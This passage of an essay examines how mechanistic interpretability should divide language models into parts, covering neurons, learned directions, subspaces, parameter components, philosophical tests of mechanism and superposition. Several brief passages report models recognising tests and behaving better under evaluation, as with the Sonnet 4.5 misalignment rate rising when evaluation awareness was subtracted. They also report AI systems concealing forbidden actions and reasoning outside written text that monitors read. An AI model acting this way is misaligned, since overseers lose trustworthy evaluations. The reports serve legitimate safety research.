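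The multiplications explain how a neuron reached a particular activation on a particular prompt. On another prompt, the same weights multiply different numbers. At each token, computing the activations of the 28 neurons takes about 344,000 multiplications, and running the whole model takes more than seven billion.

An explanation at the hardware level describes how a machine carries out the network's arithmetic. Chips round numbers to fit a limited number of bits. In one common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the format cannot represent 257. Adding 1 twice therefore gives 256, while adding 2 gives 258. Chips often use more precise formats for sums, but the order of the additions can still change a result slightly. If two tokens have almost equal logits, this slight difference can change the model's answer. An explanation at this level may hold for only one kind of chip.

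These steps do not form a single hierarchy of levels in Povich and Craver's sense. Each of the 28 neurons is a component of the addition, but the neurons write to the circles rather than making them up, so neither the neurons nor the circles are components of the other. A weight and its multiplication also belong to the same level, because the weight is an entity and the multiplication is its activity.

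A lower-level explanation can be at least as general as a higher-level one. Machamer and colleagues distinguish how much detail a description includes from how many cases it covers. "RNA makes protein" is very abstract, but as a complete account of where proteins come from, it holds only for some viruses. The formula σ(g)·u describes a lower level than the account of the months, but it holds for every MLP neuron in Llama and in many other models. An explanation loses generality when it depends on particular neurons, weights or inputs.

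Making sense of a lower level also requires knowledge of higher ones. Machamer and colleagues argue that we cannot properly understand a sodium channel without knowing its role in nerve signals. Similarly, we could not tell from a list of 344,000 multiplications that they help to add months.

### Stopping at parts with a readable meaning

One rule is to stop once a person can understand what each part means. This suits explanations meant for people, who cannot make sense of a raw list of activations.

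*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) takes this idea beyond short labels. The researchers train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without any mention of this in its output. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

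The best objection is that a readable part can hide the computation that needs explaining. Suppose a transcoder had a latent labelled "six months after August" that promoted "February". The label would be accurate and the graph short, but the explanation would leave out the addition and would not help anyone predict the answer for seven months after August.

A label can also describe when a part activates but omit its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, so someone who stopped at that label would miss what the neuron contributes to both answers.

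An account without such gaps can be intelligible and still be false. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes and that each amino acid fits into a particular kind of hole. This would have explained how amino acids are ordered in a protein, using an activity everyone understood. But the RNA at the site of protein synthesis turned out to be very similar across species, so its holes could not account for the differences between proteins.

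### Stopping at the architecture's own operations

Another rule is to stop at the units and operations that the designers built into the network. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks. He objects to training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, and then studying that model while usually ignoring the original. Stopping at neurons avoids this problem because they are part of the network being explained.

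Recent evidence makes this more attractive than it seemed a few years ago. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the paper found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

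Multiplications are as much a part of a network's architecture as neurons are, yet a complete record of them would not be a useful explanation. The architecture therefore does not determine where an explanation should stop. Researchers who stop at neurons need a further reason, such as that neurons are easier to understand or more useful for predicting behaviour.

Describing neurons separately can also leave out how they are organized. Someone could describe each of the 28 neurons correctly without noticing that their outputs add up to a position on a circle. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. An explanation of how the model gets the fact right therefore has to include how the neurons work together.

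### Stopping when more detail makes no difference

A researcher can instead stop when further detail would not change any prediction or the effect of any intervention. Povich and Craver's discussion of causal relevance gives a reason for this. When a nerve cell fires, it releases transmitter molecules because the voltage across its membrane rises. The exact arrangement of ions affects the release only through the voltage, so it is not relevant in its own right. The doubled and halved weights in the earlier example are irrelevant for the same reason.

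This rule can justify stopping at a very high level. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could learn that the original result was misleading without knowing which neurons or weights produced the direction.

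The main objection is that detail may seem irrelevant only because researchers have tested too few situations. testingthewaters points out that mechanistic interpretability was originally motivated in part by the wish to explain unexpected behaviour and anticipate problems. Subtracting a direction does not explain how the model recognises a test, so it gives little basis for predicting the model's behaviour on a new kind of test. In the "princess" example, six subcomponents seemed sufficient until Bushnaq and colleagues tried adversarial masks.

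It can also be unclear in advance which details matter. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) began with the idea that training selects some circuits over others. It found that the idea's predictions depend heavily on what exactly counts as a circuit, so what had looked like implementation details became the main problem.

This is still the most defensible of the rules, provided that researchers say which predictions and interventions they want the explanation to support. The circuit is enough to predict that Llama will add 12 and 9 when asked for the month nine months after December. Predicting the effect of damage to layer 18 requires a description of the neurons. If the same prompt gives different answers on two machines, the explanation may have to include the hardware. This fits Machamer and colleagues' view that the stopping point depends on a field's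 purposes, but it also means an explanation that is complete for one purpose may be only a sketch for another.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main goal had been to understand a network's mechanisms fully by decomposing it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on research that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it studies models at different levels of abstraction.

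Investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did, and they cannot wait for a complete account of its mechanisms. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Researchers can currently catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

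Another reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text have made more progress. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, although its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, whose team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems.

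These decisions are good evidence that nobody yet has a full mechanistic explanation of a large language model, even at companies with complete access to the weights. They are weaker evidence that such an explanation is impossible, because a team with urgent problems might postpone a feasible long-term project. Cammarata was much more optimistic only weeks earlier, writing that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, a full explanation must also cover the connections between neurons, and Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to explain most of one grammatical behaviour.

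## What makes a candidate part real

Even after researchers decide how much detail an explanation needs, they can describe the same layer as a list of neurons, a dictionary of directions, a few subspaces or a sum of weight components. Philosophers of science have proposed tests to distinguish a mechanism's real components from arbitrary pieces of a system, and interpretability researchers have added their own standards.

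### Changing the part and changing the whole

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test of constitutive relevance, the relation that makes something a component of a mechanism and not merely a cause or a correlate. A part passes if some change to its activity would change the phenomenon, and some change to the phenomenon would change the part's activity.

For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when something touches its head. If researchers disable a touch-sensing neuron and the worm no longer backs up, the neuron meets the first condition. If they tap the head and the neuron fires as the worm backs up, the neuron seems to meet the second condition.

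The second condition has a logical problem. To show that X affects Y, an experiment must change X without also changing Y by another route. But backing up consists of the activity of the worm's neurons and muscles, so nobody can change it while holding all of them fixed. *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* (Kistler, 2025) explains that anything that changes the whole must also change some of its parts at the same time, so the experiment can't show that the whole affected the part.

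Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, avoid this problem by treating the phenomenon as a process with a start and an end. Researchers intervene on the start, such as the tap, and not on the process as a whole. The revised test consists of three experiments and a check that they match:

1. Start the process while preventing the part's activity. The end result should change or fail to occur.
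2. Stimulate the part directly. The end result should occur.
3. Start the process normally. The part's activity should occur along with the end result.
4. Check that the activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and in an overlapping range.

The check excludes false connections between experiments. For example, brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing never makes it fire fast enough to die.

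All three experiments have counterparts in a neural network. Ablation prevents a part's activity, patching or steering stimulates it, and recording activations on a prompt shows what the part normally does. Researchers often don't check their interventions against this normal activity. For example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of latents by setting them to negative values, which those latents never take in normal use.

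Even a part that passes all four steps may be doubtful. In Makelov and colleagues' example of the subspace illusion, the direction (0.71, 0.71) passes because the position along it changes with the prompt, and both ablating it and patching it within its normal range change the output. The problem is visible only in the whole activation, which takes a value that neither prompt produces. For networks, the check should therefore cover the whole activation, not just the proposed part.

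The experiments can also miss real components. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn. It is part of the drive mechanism, but pedalling doesn't change it, and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. Weights likewise stay fixed from prompt to prompt, so a parameter component can pass the experiments only if researchers record what it contributes on each prompt, such as how much it writes along its output direction.

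Removal tests can also miss redundant components. Removing one kidney may have no measurable effect because the other compensates, and removing any one of Shilov and colleagues' six "an" neurons had almost no effect either. Kaiser discusses a criterion that could help. It counts something as a component if it belongs to a set of parts that is sufficient for the phenomenon but would not be sufficient without it. If either of two neurons can produce a word alone, both count. However, this criterion has trouble excluding things that merely correlate with the phenomenon.

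### Whether the test keeps the levels apart

Craver and colleagues conclude that a component is whatever lies causally between the start and end of a process. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that this reduces the relation between part and whole to ordinary causation. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, also reject the claim that the new test keeps the spirit of the old one.

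Kistler objects that the account eliminates mechanisms with several levels. If a neuron is just a link between the tap and the movement, we can replace it with the chain of molecular events between its input and output. We can then replace each molecular event in the same way, until only a chain of the most basic events remains and the neuron is just a label for part of that chain. In a language model, the chain would consist of individual multiplications, and neurons, directions and subspaces would all be labels. Kistler argues that there is strong reason to think whole worms and whole neurons are real, because scientists manipulate and measure them.

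Kistler's own proposal, which he describes as a raw sketch, has two steps. Researchers first establish causal relations, using methods suited to each level. They touch the worm's head with an instrument of about the same size, measure a neuron with an electrode a moment later, and then watch the whole worm. This gives a separate causal model for each proposed part. They then combine the models, using location and timing to work out which activities belong to which larger ones. The neuron's firing counts as a component of backing up if it passes the experiments, happens inside the worm and falls between the touch and the movement.

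This applies fairly well to networks, where the order of the layers can stand in for time. But location doesn't help researchers choose between neurons and directions, because a direction may involve every neuron in a layer.

### Detection by independent methods

The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed that we have good reason to consider something real if several independent methods detect it, because different methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. He called this agreement between methods robustness.

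The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters is a good example. Gurnee and colleagues found it both through the latents of a sparse dictionary and by averaging activations at each character count. Changing the curve's subspace changed the model's line breaks. The individual latents are less robust, since another dictionary could divide the same curve at different points.

It is often unclear whether two methods are independent. Two sparse autoencoders with different random seeds share a training objective, so both may absorb the same feature. The neuron groups and latent groups for the Dallas question agree, but both teams sorted the parts by hand, so the agreement may partly reflect the steps the teams expected to find.

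### The carving objection

Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* argues that philosophers of mechanism have no workable standard for dividing a system into parts. Her example is a biological neuron, which releases transmitter molecules when it receives them. The textbook explanation describes channels, membranes and ions. She instead divides the neuron into four large chunks along its length. Transmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases transmitters. This account is true and causal, but it is a poor explanation.

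She then considers the standards that might exclude quarter-neurons:

- **Robustness.** Several devices can detect the properties of a quarter-neuron. No device detects where one part ends and another begins. An electron micrograph, for example, maps the density of material, and the scientist decides which regions to count as parts.
- **Stability.** A quarter-neuron changes whenever anything inside it changes, so it may seem less stable than a channel. But its relevant property, passing the signal on, lasts for as long as the whole neuron works.
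- **Mutual manipulability.** Changing a quarter-neuron's input can change what the neuron releases, and exposing the neuron to transmitters changes the quarter-neuron's output.

One could simply accept the parts that scientists use. Franklin-Hall replies that this would only report their practice without explaining what makes it good.

We can construct a similar case in a language model by dividing the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B into four blocks of 3,584 by index. Each block's activity changes with the prompt, and removing a block would probably change some answers. But nobody could learn from these blocks how the model adds months. Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons are far more informative, since ablating that tiny share of the layer badly disrupts addition. So a useful test would compare a proposed part with arbitrary parts of the same size, instead of only checking whether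 it has an effect.

### Compression

Another way to separate good parts from arbitrary ones is to check whether they give a short description that accounts for a lot. In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing all of it, even if the description has to allow for exceptions.

Suppose a model answers 144 questions about which month comes 1 to 12 months after a given month. Each answer takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, so the full list of answers takes about 516 bits. Suppose also that a rule for counting months takes 100 bits, and the model's answers follow it on all but 10 questions. Each exception takes about 7.2 bits to identify the question and 3.6 to give the answer, so the rule and its exceptions take about 208 bits. That is fewer than the full list takes, so by Dennett's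 standard the rule is a real pattern in the answers. With 39 or more exceptions, the full list would be shorter.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) equate structure with compressibility and argue that a network that generalizes has learned some of the structure in its training data. They add that a compressed description must also help someone understand the network, which a zip file usually does not.

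Compression partly answers Franklin-Hall. One short description covers most of what the 28 neurons contribute to addition, while each of the four blocks in layer 18 would need a long description because it contains thousands of neurons with unrelated functions.

But the shortest description may not identify the right parts. A rule that moves around a circle of twelve months describes Llama's answers to questions about months just as well as the ordinary addition it actually uses. Researchers therefore have to compress both the internal activations and the outputs. Even that can mislead, because a sparse autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty through absorption, which mixes features that have separate directions. The penalty is also only a rough measure of description length, since it doesn't count the length of the dictionary.

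### What each kind of evidence supports

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The examples come from experiments and calculations described earlier.

| Claim about the feature | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Some decoder beats a prediction that ignores the activations | A linear decoder recovers half the variance of "French" when it shares a dimension with "dogs" |
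| Accessible | A stated type of decoder recovers the value to within a set tolerance | A linear decoder recovers months with an R² of 0.98 |
| Identified | A method recovers the feature's direction, up to sign and length | TopK autoencoders recover 99.9% of equally common directions in artificial data |
| Replaceable | A reconstruction can replace the activations without changing behaviour | A tensor-product formula replaces vectors in GPT-OSS-20b with little effect |
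| Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs from 8 to 6 |
| Mechanistically faithful | The account predicts effects it was not fitted to | A circuit for closing brackets predicts mistakes on long lists |

Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others. A decoder can recover a feature's value even if nobody has identified its direction, and a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour without matching its computation. Identification comes closest to supporting a realist view, but researchers can test it directly only when they already know the true directions. They don't know them in a real language model, so they must rely on the other kinds of evidence.

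Hu and colleagues concentrate on the steps between such claims. Once researchers have a candidate unit, they should check whether the network uses the information the unit carries, what operation the unit performs, how it depends on other units, and what stays the same across conditions. Each result may depend on how they measured it.

When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing is disrupted at once, but after permanent damage to the region they recover their song. Sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits, so it exaggerates the region's own role. Ablating part of a trained network is similarly sudden and may exaggerate that part's role too.

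In mice, both sides of a motor area hold the plan for a movement during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either side can therefore keep the plan and help restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

Hu and colleagues' last step may show that the original unit was the wrong choice. For example, some circuits use much the same algorithm throughout training and across model sizes, even though different components carry it out.

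### Many perfect explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether strict enough tests would leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" tested both of the main strategies in interpretability research on a network that computes XOR. The first strategy was to look for circuits that computed XOR without the rest of the network, then for logical operations that matched each neuron's activity. Many circuits worked perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. The second was to start with two algorithms for XOR and look for neurons that could play the role of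 each algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

For example, an invented network has two hidden neurons. The first computes ReLU(a + b), the second computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. An output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
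| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two interpretations fit every row of the truth table. We could say that the first neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, the second detects whether both are, and the output is 1 only when the first condition holds and the second doesn't. Or we could say that the first neuron already computes XOR, if we read an activity of 1 as "yes" and 0 or 2 as "no", and that the output copies its answer.

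An intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. If both inputs are 1 and we change the first neuron's activity from 2 to 1, the second interpretation predicts an output of 1. The actual output is 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0, as the first interpretation predicts. Interventions therefore rule out some explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that several could get a perfect score on interchange interventions.

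These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A language model allows many more tests, but it also has many more possible circuits and algorithms. The result shows that perfect scores on these tests don't establish that an explanation is the only one, though it doesn't prove that language models have many perfect explanations.

### One correct decomposition or many

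The phrase "carving neural networks at their joints" comes from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Williams and colleagues argue that this metaphor assumes a network has one natural set of parts, whatever a researcher wants to explain. They point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the true one. On their view, feature splitting need not be a failure, because a coarse dictionary and a fine one may suit different purposes. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

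As Kaiser explains, realists can agree that scientists choose which phenomenon to study and still hold that this choice fixes which parts belong to its mechanism. Each phenomenon would have one correct set of parts, though the set would differ between phenomena.

Méloux and colleagues' experiment challenges this view more directly, because they kept the behaviour and the method of explanation fixed and still found incompatible explanations. A realist could reply that one explanation was correct and the tests were too weak to identify it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard. They argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its internal computations, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match the network's activations at every layer as well as its outputs.

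Requiring an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations would exclude one that reaches the right answer through the wrong intermediate steps, but it doesn't determine which axes to use. Neuron activities and coordinates along a set of tilted directions can both reproduce an activation exactly. A realist needs a further reason to prefer one, for example that later layers read along the tilted directions or that these directions describe many inputs more briefly.

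Pluralists can still call some decompositions wrong. Many of the pruned circuits for "him" and "her", for example, fail on same-gender sentences that the full model usually gets right, so they misdescribe the model, whatever a researcher wants to use them for. Two accounts can also contradict each other, for example about whether a later latent depends on a chain of earlier ones, and researchers can check this by interrupting the chain.

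A pluralist can call the four arbitrary blocks of neurons useless for explaining how the model adds, but not false. This judgment is only meaningful if researchers state their purpose in advance, since otherwise they could defend almost any decomposition by finding a purpose it serves. They also need to limit how complicated the map between explanation and network may be, because a flexible enough nonlinear map can align almost any algorithm with a network.

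Realists and pluralists therefore disagree most clearly when two decompositions predict the same results for every intervention. For example, the identity matrix splits equally well along the neuron axes or along rotated ones. A pluralist can accept both decompositions, while a realist must either find some further difference between them or accept that they describe the same thing. The second option seems more reasonable, but it applies only when the predictions agree, and researchers have rarely checked this for the decompositions of large models.

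### The four candidates against the tests

None of the four candidates passes every test, and the evidence for each comes from different models and tasks. The table gives one result for each test, so it is not a ranking. The comparison "Better than arbitrary parts" is needed to answer Franklin-Hall's objection.

| Test | Neurons | Learned directions | Subspaces | Parameter components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
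| Changing the part changes the behaviour | Ablating 28 neurons disrupts addition | Replacing Texas latents with California ones changes "Austin" to "Sacramento" | Swapping a subspace changes the month the model counts from | Ablating one subcomponent changes "her" to "his" |
| Independent detection | Neurons and latents gave the same groups for Dallas, in different models | About half of GPT-2's latents recur in nearly all training runs | Latents and average activations trace the same counting curve | The number of parts is stable across dictionary sizes, but the parts differ between seeds |
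| Compression | About 200 neurons explain verb agreement, but with about 100,000 connections | Graphs are short but leave unexplained errors | One rotation of a curve replaces many latents | A token needs about 2% of the live subcomponents |
| Better than arbitrary parts | Neurons match more concepts than randomly rotated axes do | Nearly random directions score almost as well on common measures | Linear maps work well only on trained models, while nonlinear maps also work on random ones | Partial removal excludes a lookup table |
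| Predicting new effects | A circuit in a sparse model predicted mistakes with brackets | Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the expected 92 | Moving the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months gave "February" | Predictions fail under a long adversarial search |

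## Whether superposition defeats localization

Superposition can look like a reason to give up on finding a network's parts. The argument runs as follows:

1. A mechanism consists of parts with distinct functions.
2. In superposition, each neuron and each weight serves many functions.
3. So a network in superposition has no such parts, and nobody can explain it as a mechanism.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the second premise covers only neurons and weights. A direction, a subspace or a parameter component might still have a distinct function. Defenders of the argument would also have to show that every other way of dividing the network fails.

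### Sixteen propositions in one network

The fullest early version of the argument is about beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that if certain connectionist models of memory are right, beliefs do not exist, but they take no position on whether the models are right.

In their view, common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete. People can lose one belief at a time, as when Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. One belief can also be active while another is idle. Suppose a butler claims that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes the hotel is closed and the train is out of service, so either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes there is a fact about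 which belief did so, or whether both did.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, for a total of 73 weights and biases (constants added to a unit's input). After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Many of the weights contributed to each answer, and each weight helped store many propositions. *Distributed vs. local representation* notes that this is normal for such networks.

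They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and the researchers could not identify any part of Network B that held the extra proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored proposition played a role in an answer. They added that the many networks that store "Dogs have fur" do not form a natural kind, because these networks have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe.

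One objection is that a belief might be a pattern of activity in the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a pattern lasts only while the network processes an input, whereas people hold beliefs for years. The network's dispositions to produce patterns do last, but the same weights underlie all of them, so one disposition cannot be active while the others are idle. Ramsey and colleagues do not prove that the network lacks a hidden discrete code, and they concede that finding one would seriously undermine their argument.

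Their point about patterns matters less for mechanistic explanation, because an explanation of one answer can use states that exist only while the network produces that answer. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, proposes that clusters of activation patterns are the units that carry content in such networks. These clusters are one candidate for the hidden code.

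### Whether the replies succeed

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, argue against the assumption that if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. They offer a small network as a counterexample. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, writes that one can add or delete a single representation in this network, even though each representation is distributed.

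An even simpler invented example shows how this is possible. An output unit has two weights, (1/3, 1/3), and stores two facts. The input for "Dogs have fur" is (2, 1) and the input for "Fish have fins" is (1, 2). The output is 1 for both. We can write the weights as a sum of two components:

| Weights | Output for "Dogs have fur" | Output for "Fish have fins" |
|---|---|---|
| Fur component (2/3, −1/3) | 1 | 0 |
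| Fins component (−1/3, 2/3) | 0 | 1 |
| Sum (1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 1 |

Both facts depend on both weights, but each fact has its own component. The fins component contributes nothing to the answer about dogs, so it is idle in the sense that Ramsey and colleagues thought impossible. Removing the fur component changes both weights but deletes only one fact. Widespread differences between Networks A and B are therefore weak evidence against discrete storage. Separately trained networks can also differ for reasons unrelated to what they store. For example, Network A's four hidden units, along with their weights, can be arranged in 24 ways without changing the network's outputs.

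Each of these components belongs to a single fact, but that does not make it any less distributed. It is spread over both weights, and neither weight belongs to one fact. Discrete components of this kind are all that someone looking for a mechanism's parts needs.

However, this method can't always separate the answers. Suppose the same unit also has to answer "Cats have paws", with the input (1, 1). This input is a third of the sum of the other two, so its output is always a third of the sum of their outputs. Editing the two weights therefore can't change the answer about cats without changing at least one of the other answers. Network A has 73 adjustable numbers for 16 propositions, so it may have room for separate components, but the count alone doesn't show whether training produced them.

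Egan objects more generally that Ramsey and colleagues never show why a representation must be a discrete structure to be a cause. She argues that a gene can cause a disease even if its molecules do not form a unit in biochemistry. This argument may defend beliefs as real causes, but it doesn't defend localization, because it allows a belief to be a cause when no part of the network's mechanism corresponds to it.

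The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that we identify active beliefs by asking what would have happened without them. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but would still have called without the belief that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that this test fails when another belief could have led to the same result. If Clouseau had lacked the belief about the train, his belief about the hotel might have led him to the same conclusion, even if he did not use the hotel belief on this occasion.

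Once researchers have found the two components in a network, they can get around this problem by holding the hotel component at its value from the original run while they remove the train component. If the conclusion disappears, the train component was responsible.

Smolensky argued in 1995 that such networks do share properties that could support general laws about beliefs. In the invented example, every pair of weights (a, b) that stores "Dogs have fur" satisfies 2a + b = 1. This is a weak shared property, since it only restates that the network gives the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism describes better evidence from an experiment by Laakso and Cottrell, in which networks with different structures developed strongly similar activation patterns when trained on the same task.

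Propositions may also be the wrong units for Network A. It correctly answered that cats have legs, although that proposition was not in its training data, so it probably did not store each proposition separately. The input codes are further evidence of this, because the code for "legs" is the code for "scales" plus the code for "fins". Adding the fins code to the scales code has to change the answer from false to true for dogs, which have legs but not scales, and from true to false for fish, which have scales but not legs. No fixed contribution from the fins code could do both, so the hidden units must combine information about the animal with information about the body part.

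Ramsey and colleagues could therefore be right that Network A has no separate part for each belief. The network could still have other parts, because its task may divide into operations that combine animals with body parts.

### Three senses of "localized"

Superposition affects three kinds of localization differently. In the first, a function has a place of its own, such as a group of neurons with no other function. In the second, it has a direction or component that researchers can read separately. In the third, researchers can change the part where it is localized without disturbing other functions.

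After the 45-degree rotation described earlier, neither the French feature nor the dog feature has its own neuron, but researchers can still read or change either one exactly.

When the three directions for French, dogs and chess are 120 degrees apart, a text about dogs that is not in French gives the activation (−0.5, 0.87). After the ReLU, the reading is 1 for dogs and 0 for the others. If a researcher ablates French by removing everything along its direction, (1, 0), the activation becomes (0, 0.87) and the reading for dogs falls to 0.75, even though the text is not in French. A more careful edit subtracts the French direction multiplied by its reading after the ReLU, which is 0 here, so nothing changes. Researchers can therefore change one feature at a time if features rarely occur together and the edit depends on which are active.

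If the text is in French and about dogs, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and both readings are 0.5. The careful edit again leaves (0, 0.87), so the reading for dogs is 0.75 when it should be 1. An exact edit needs a decoder that can recover the true strengths, and no decoder can do this if all three features are often present.

Features whose combinations follow a pattern, such as the months in Prieto and colleagues' work, can still be read. But they are harder to change individually, because strengthening "December" also raises the reading for "Christmas".

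| Sense of "localized" | Rotation | Overlap, rarely active together | Overlap, often active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has neurons of its own | No | No | No |
| Can be read separately | Exactly | Almost exactly, with a suitable decoder | Only if the combinations follow a pattern or few features are active |
| Can be changed separately | Exactly | Yes, if the edit depends on what is active | Often only approximately, and sometimes not at all |

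Even in the last column, a function may still have a place on a larger scale, such as one layer.

### The stronger case for defeat

Strengthening one feature in superposition also changes the readings of other features, because their directions overlap. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a typical pair of directions has a dot product of at least about 0.03 in size, so strengthening one feature by 1 moves each of the other 9,999 readings by about 0.03. The squares of these unintended changes add up to about 9, compared with 1 for the intended change. A change of 0.03 would not activate a later neuron that reads one feature and has a threshold of 0.1, but a neuron that adds up 100 readings that all moved in the same direction would receive a change of about 3.

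The evidence from real models is mixed. Makelov and colleagues could edit names in GPT-2 precisely, while Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial search found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that ruined a model's predictions. Side effects make localization a matter of degree, but it is still informative if an edit affects its target much more than anything else. Researchers therefore need to measure the side effects as well as the intended effect.

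**Some combinations are indistinguishable.** French, dogs and chess together produce the same activation as none of them. Later layers that receive only this activation can't treat the two cases differently, so the network has no function for distinguishing them that could be localized. A good account of the mechanism should predict the resulting mistakes. In a transformer, one also has to check that the missing information doesn't reach later layers through another token.

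**Computation may not divide by feature, even when storage does.** Stored features add together, but a nonlinearity can make their effects inseparable. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is 1 if a text is in French and b is 1 if it mentions a dog. Its activity is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature removes all of the activity, so crediting half to each makes no sense. The neuron should instead be assigned the function of detecting the combination.

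That answer is less convincing when a neuron contributes to many combinations at once. Researchers could still switch the output of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network from one feature to another by moving activations between overlapping sets of neurons, so the network's functions were at least partly separable. It is unclear whether this is true of large models.

**Several decompositions may fit.** Méloux and colleagues found many perfect explanations of one tiny network. This threatens the claim that a function has a unique location, but not the claim that it can be localized. If two decompositions each provide a part that researchers can read and change separately, the function is localized in both. If the decompositions predict different results for some intervention, researchers can test which is right.

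### Evidence that a function has no location

Because of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, it is impossible to rule out every decomposition without first limiting what counts as one. Researchers therefore have to fix the allowed parts in advance, for example subspaces of at most 16 dimensions or sums of a few rank-one weight components. The following results together would then be strong evidence that a function is not localizable in any of the allowed ways:

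- The model performs the function reliably on new inputs, so there is something to find.
- No small part is enough to produce the function. Removing any small part also does no more damage than removing random parts of the same size, even when researchers block possible backups.
- Every edit that changes the function changes unrelated functions about as much, even if the edit can depend on which features are active.
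- The same search succeeds on a comparable network whose parts researchers already know. Otherwise, the search method may be at fault.

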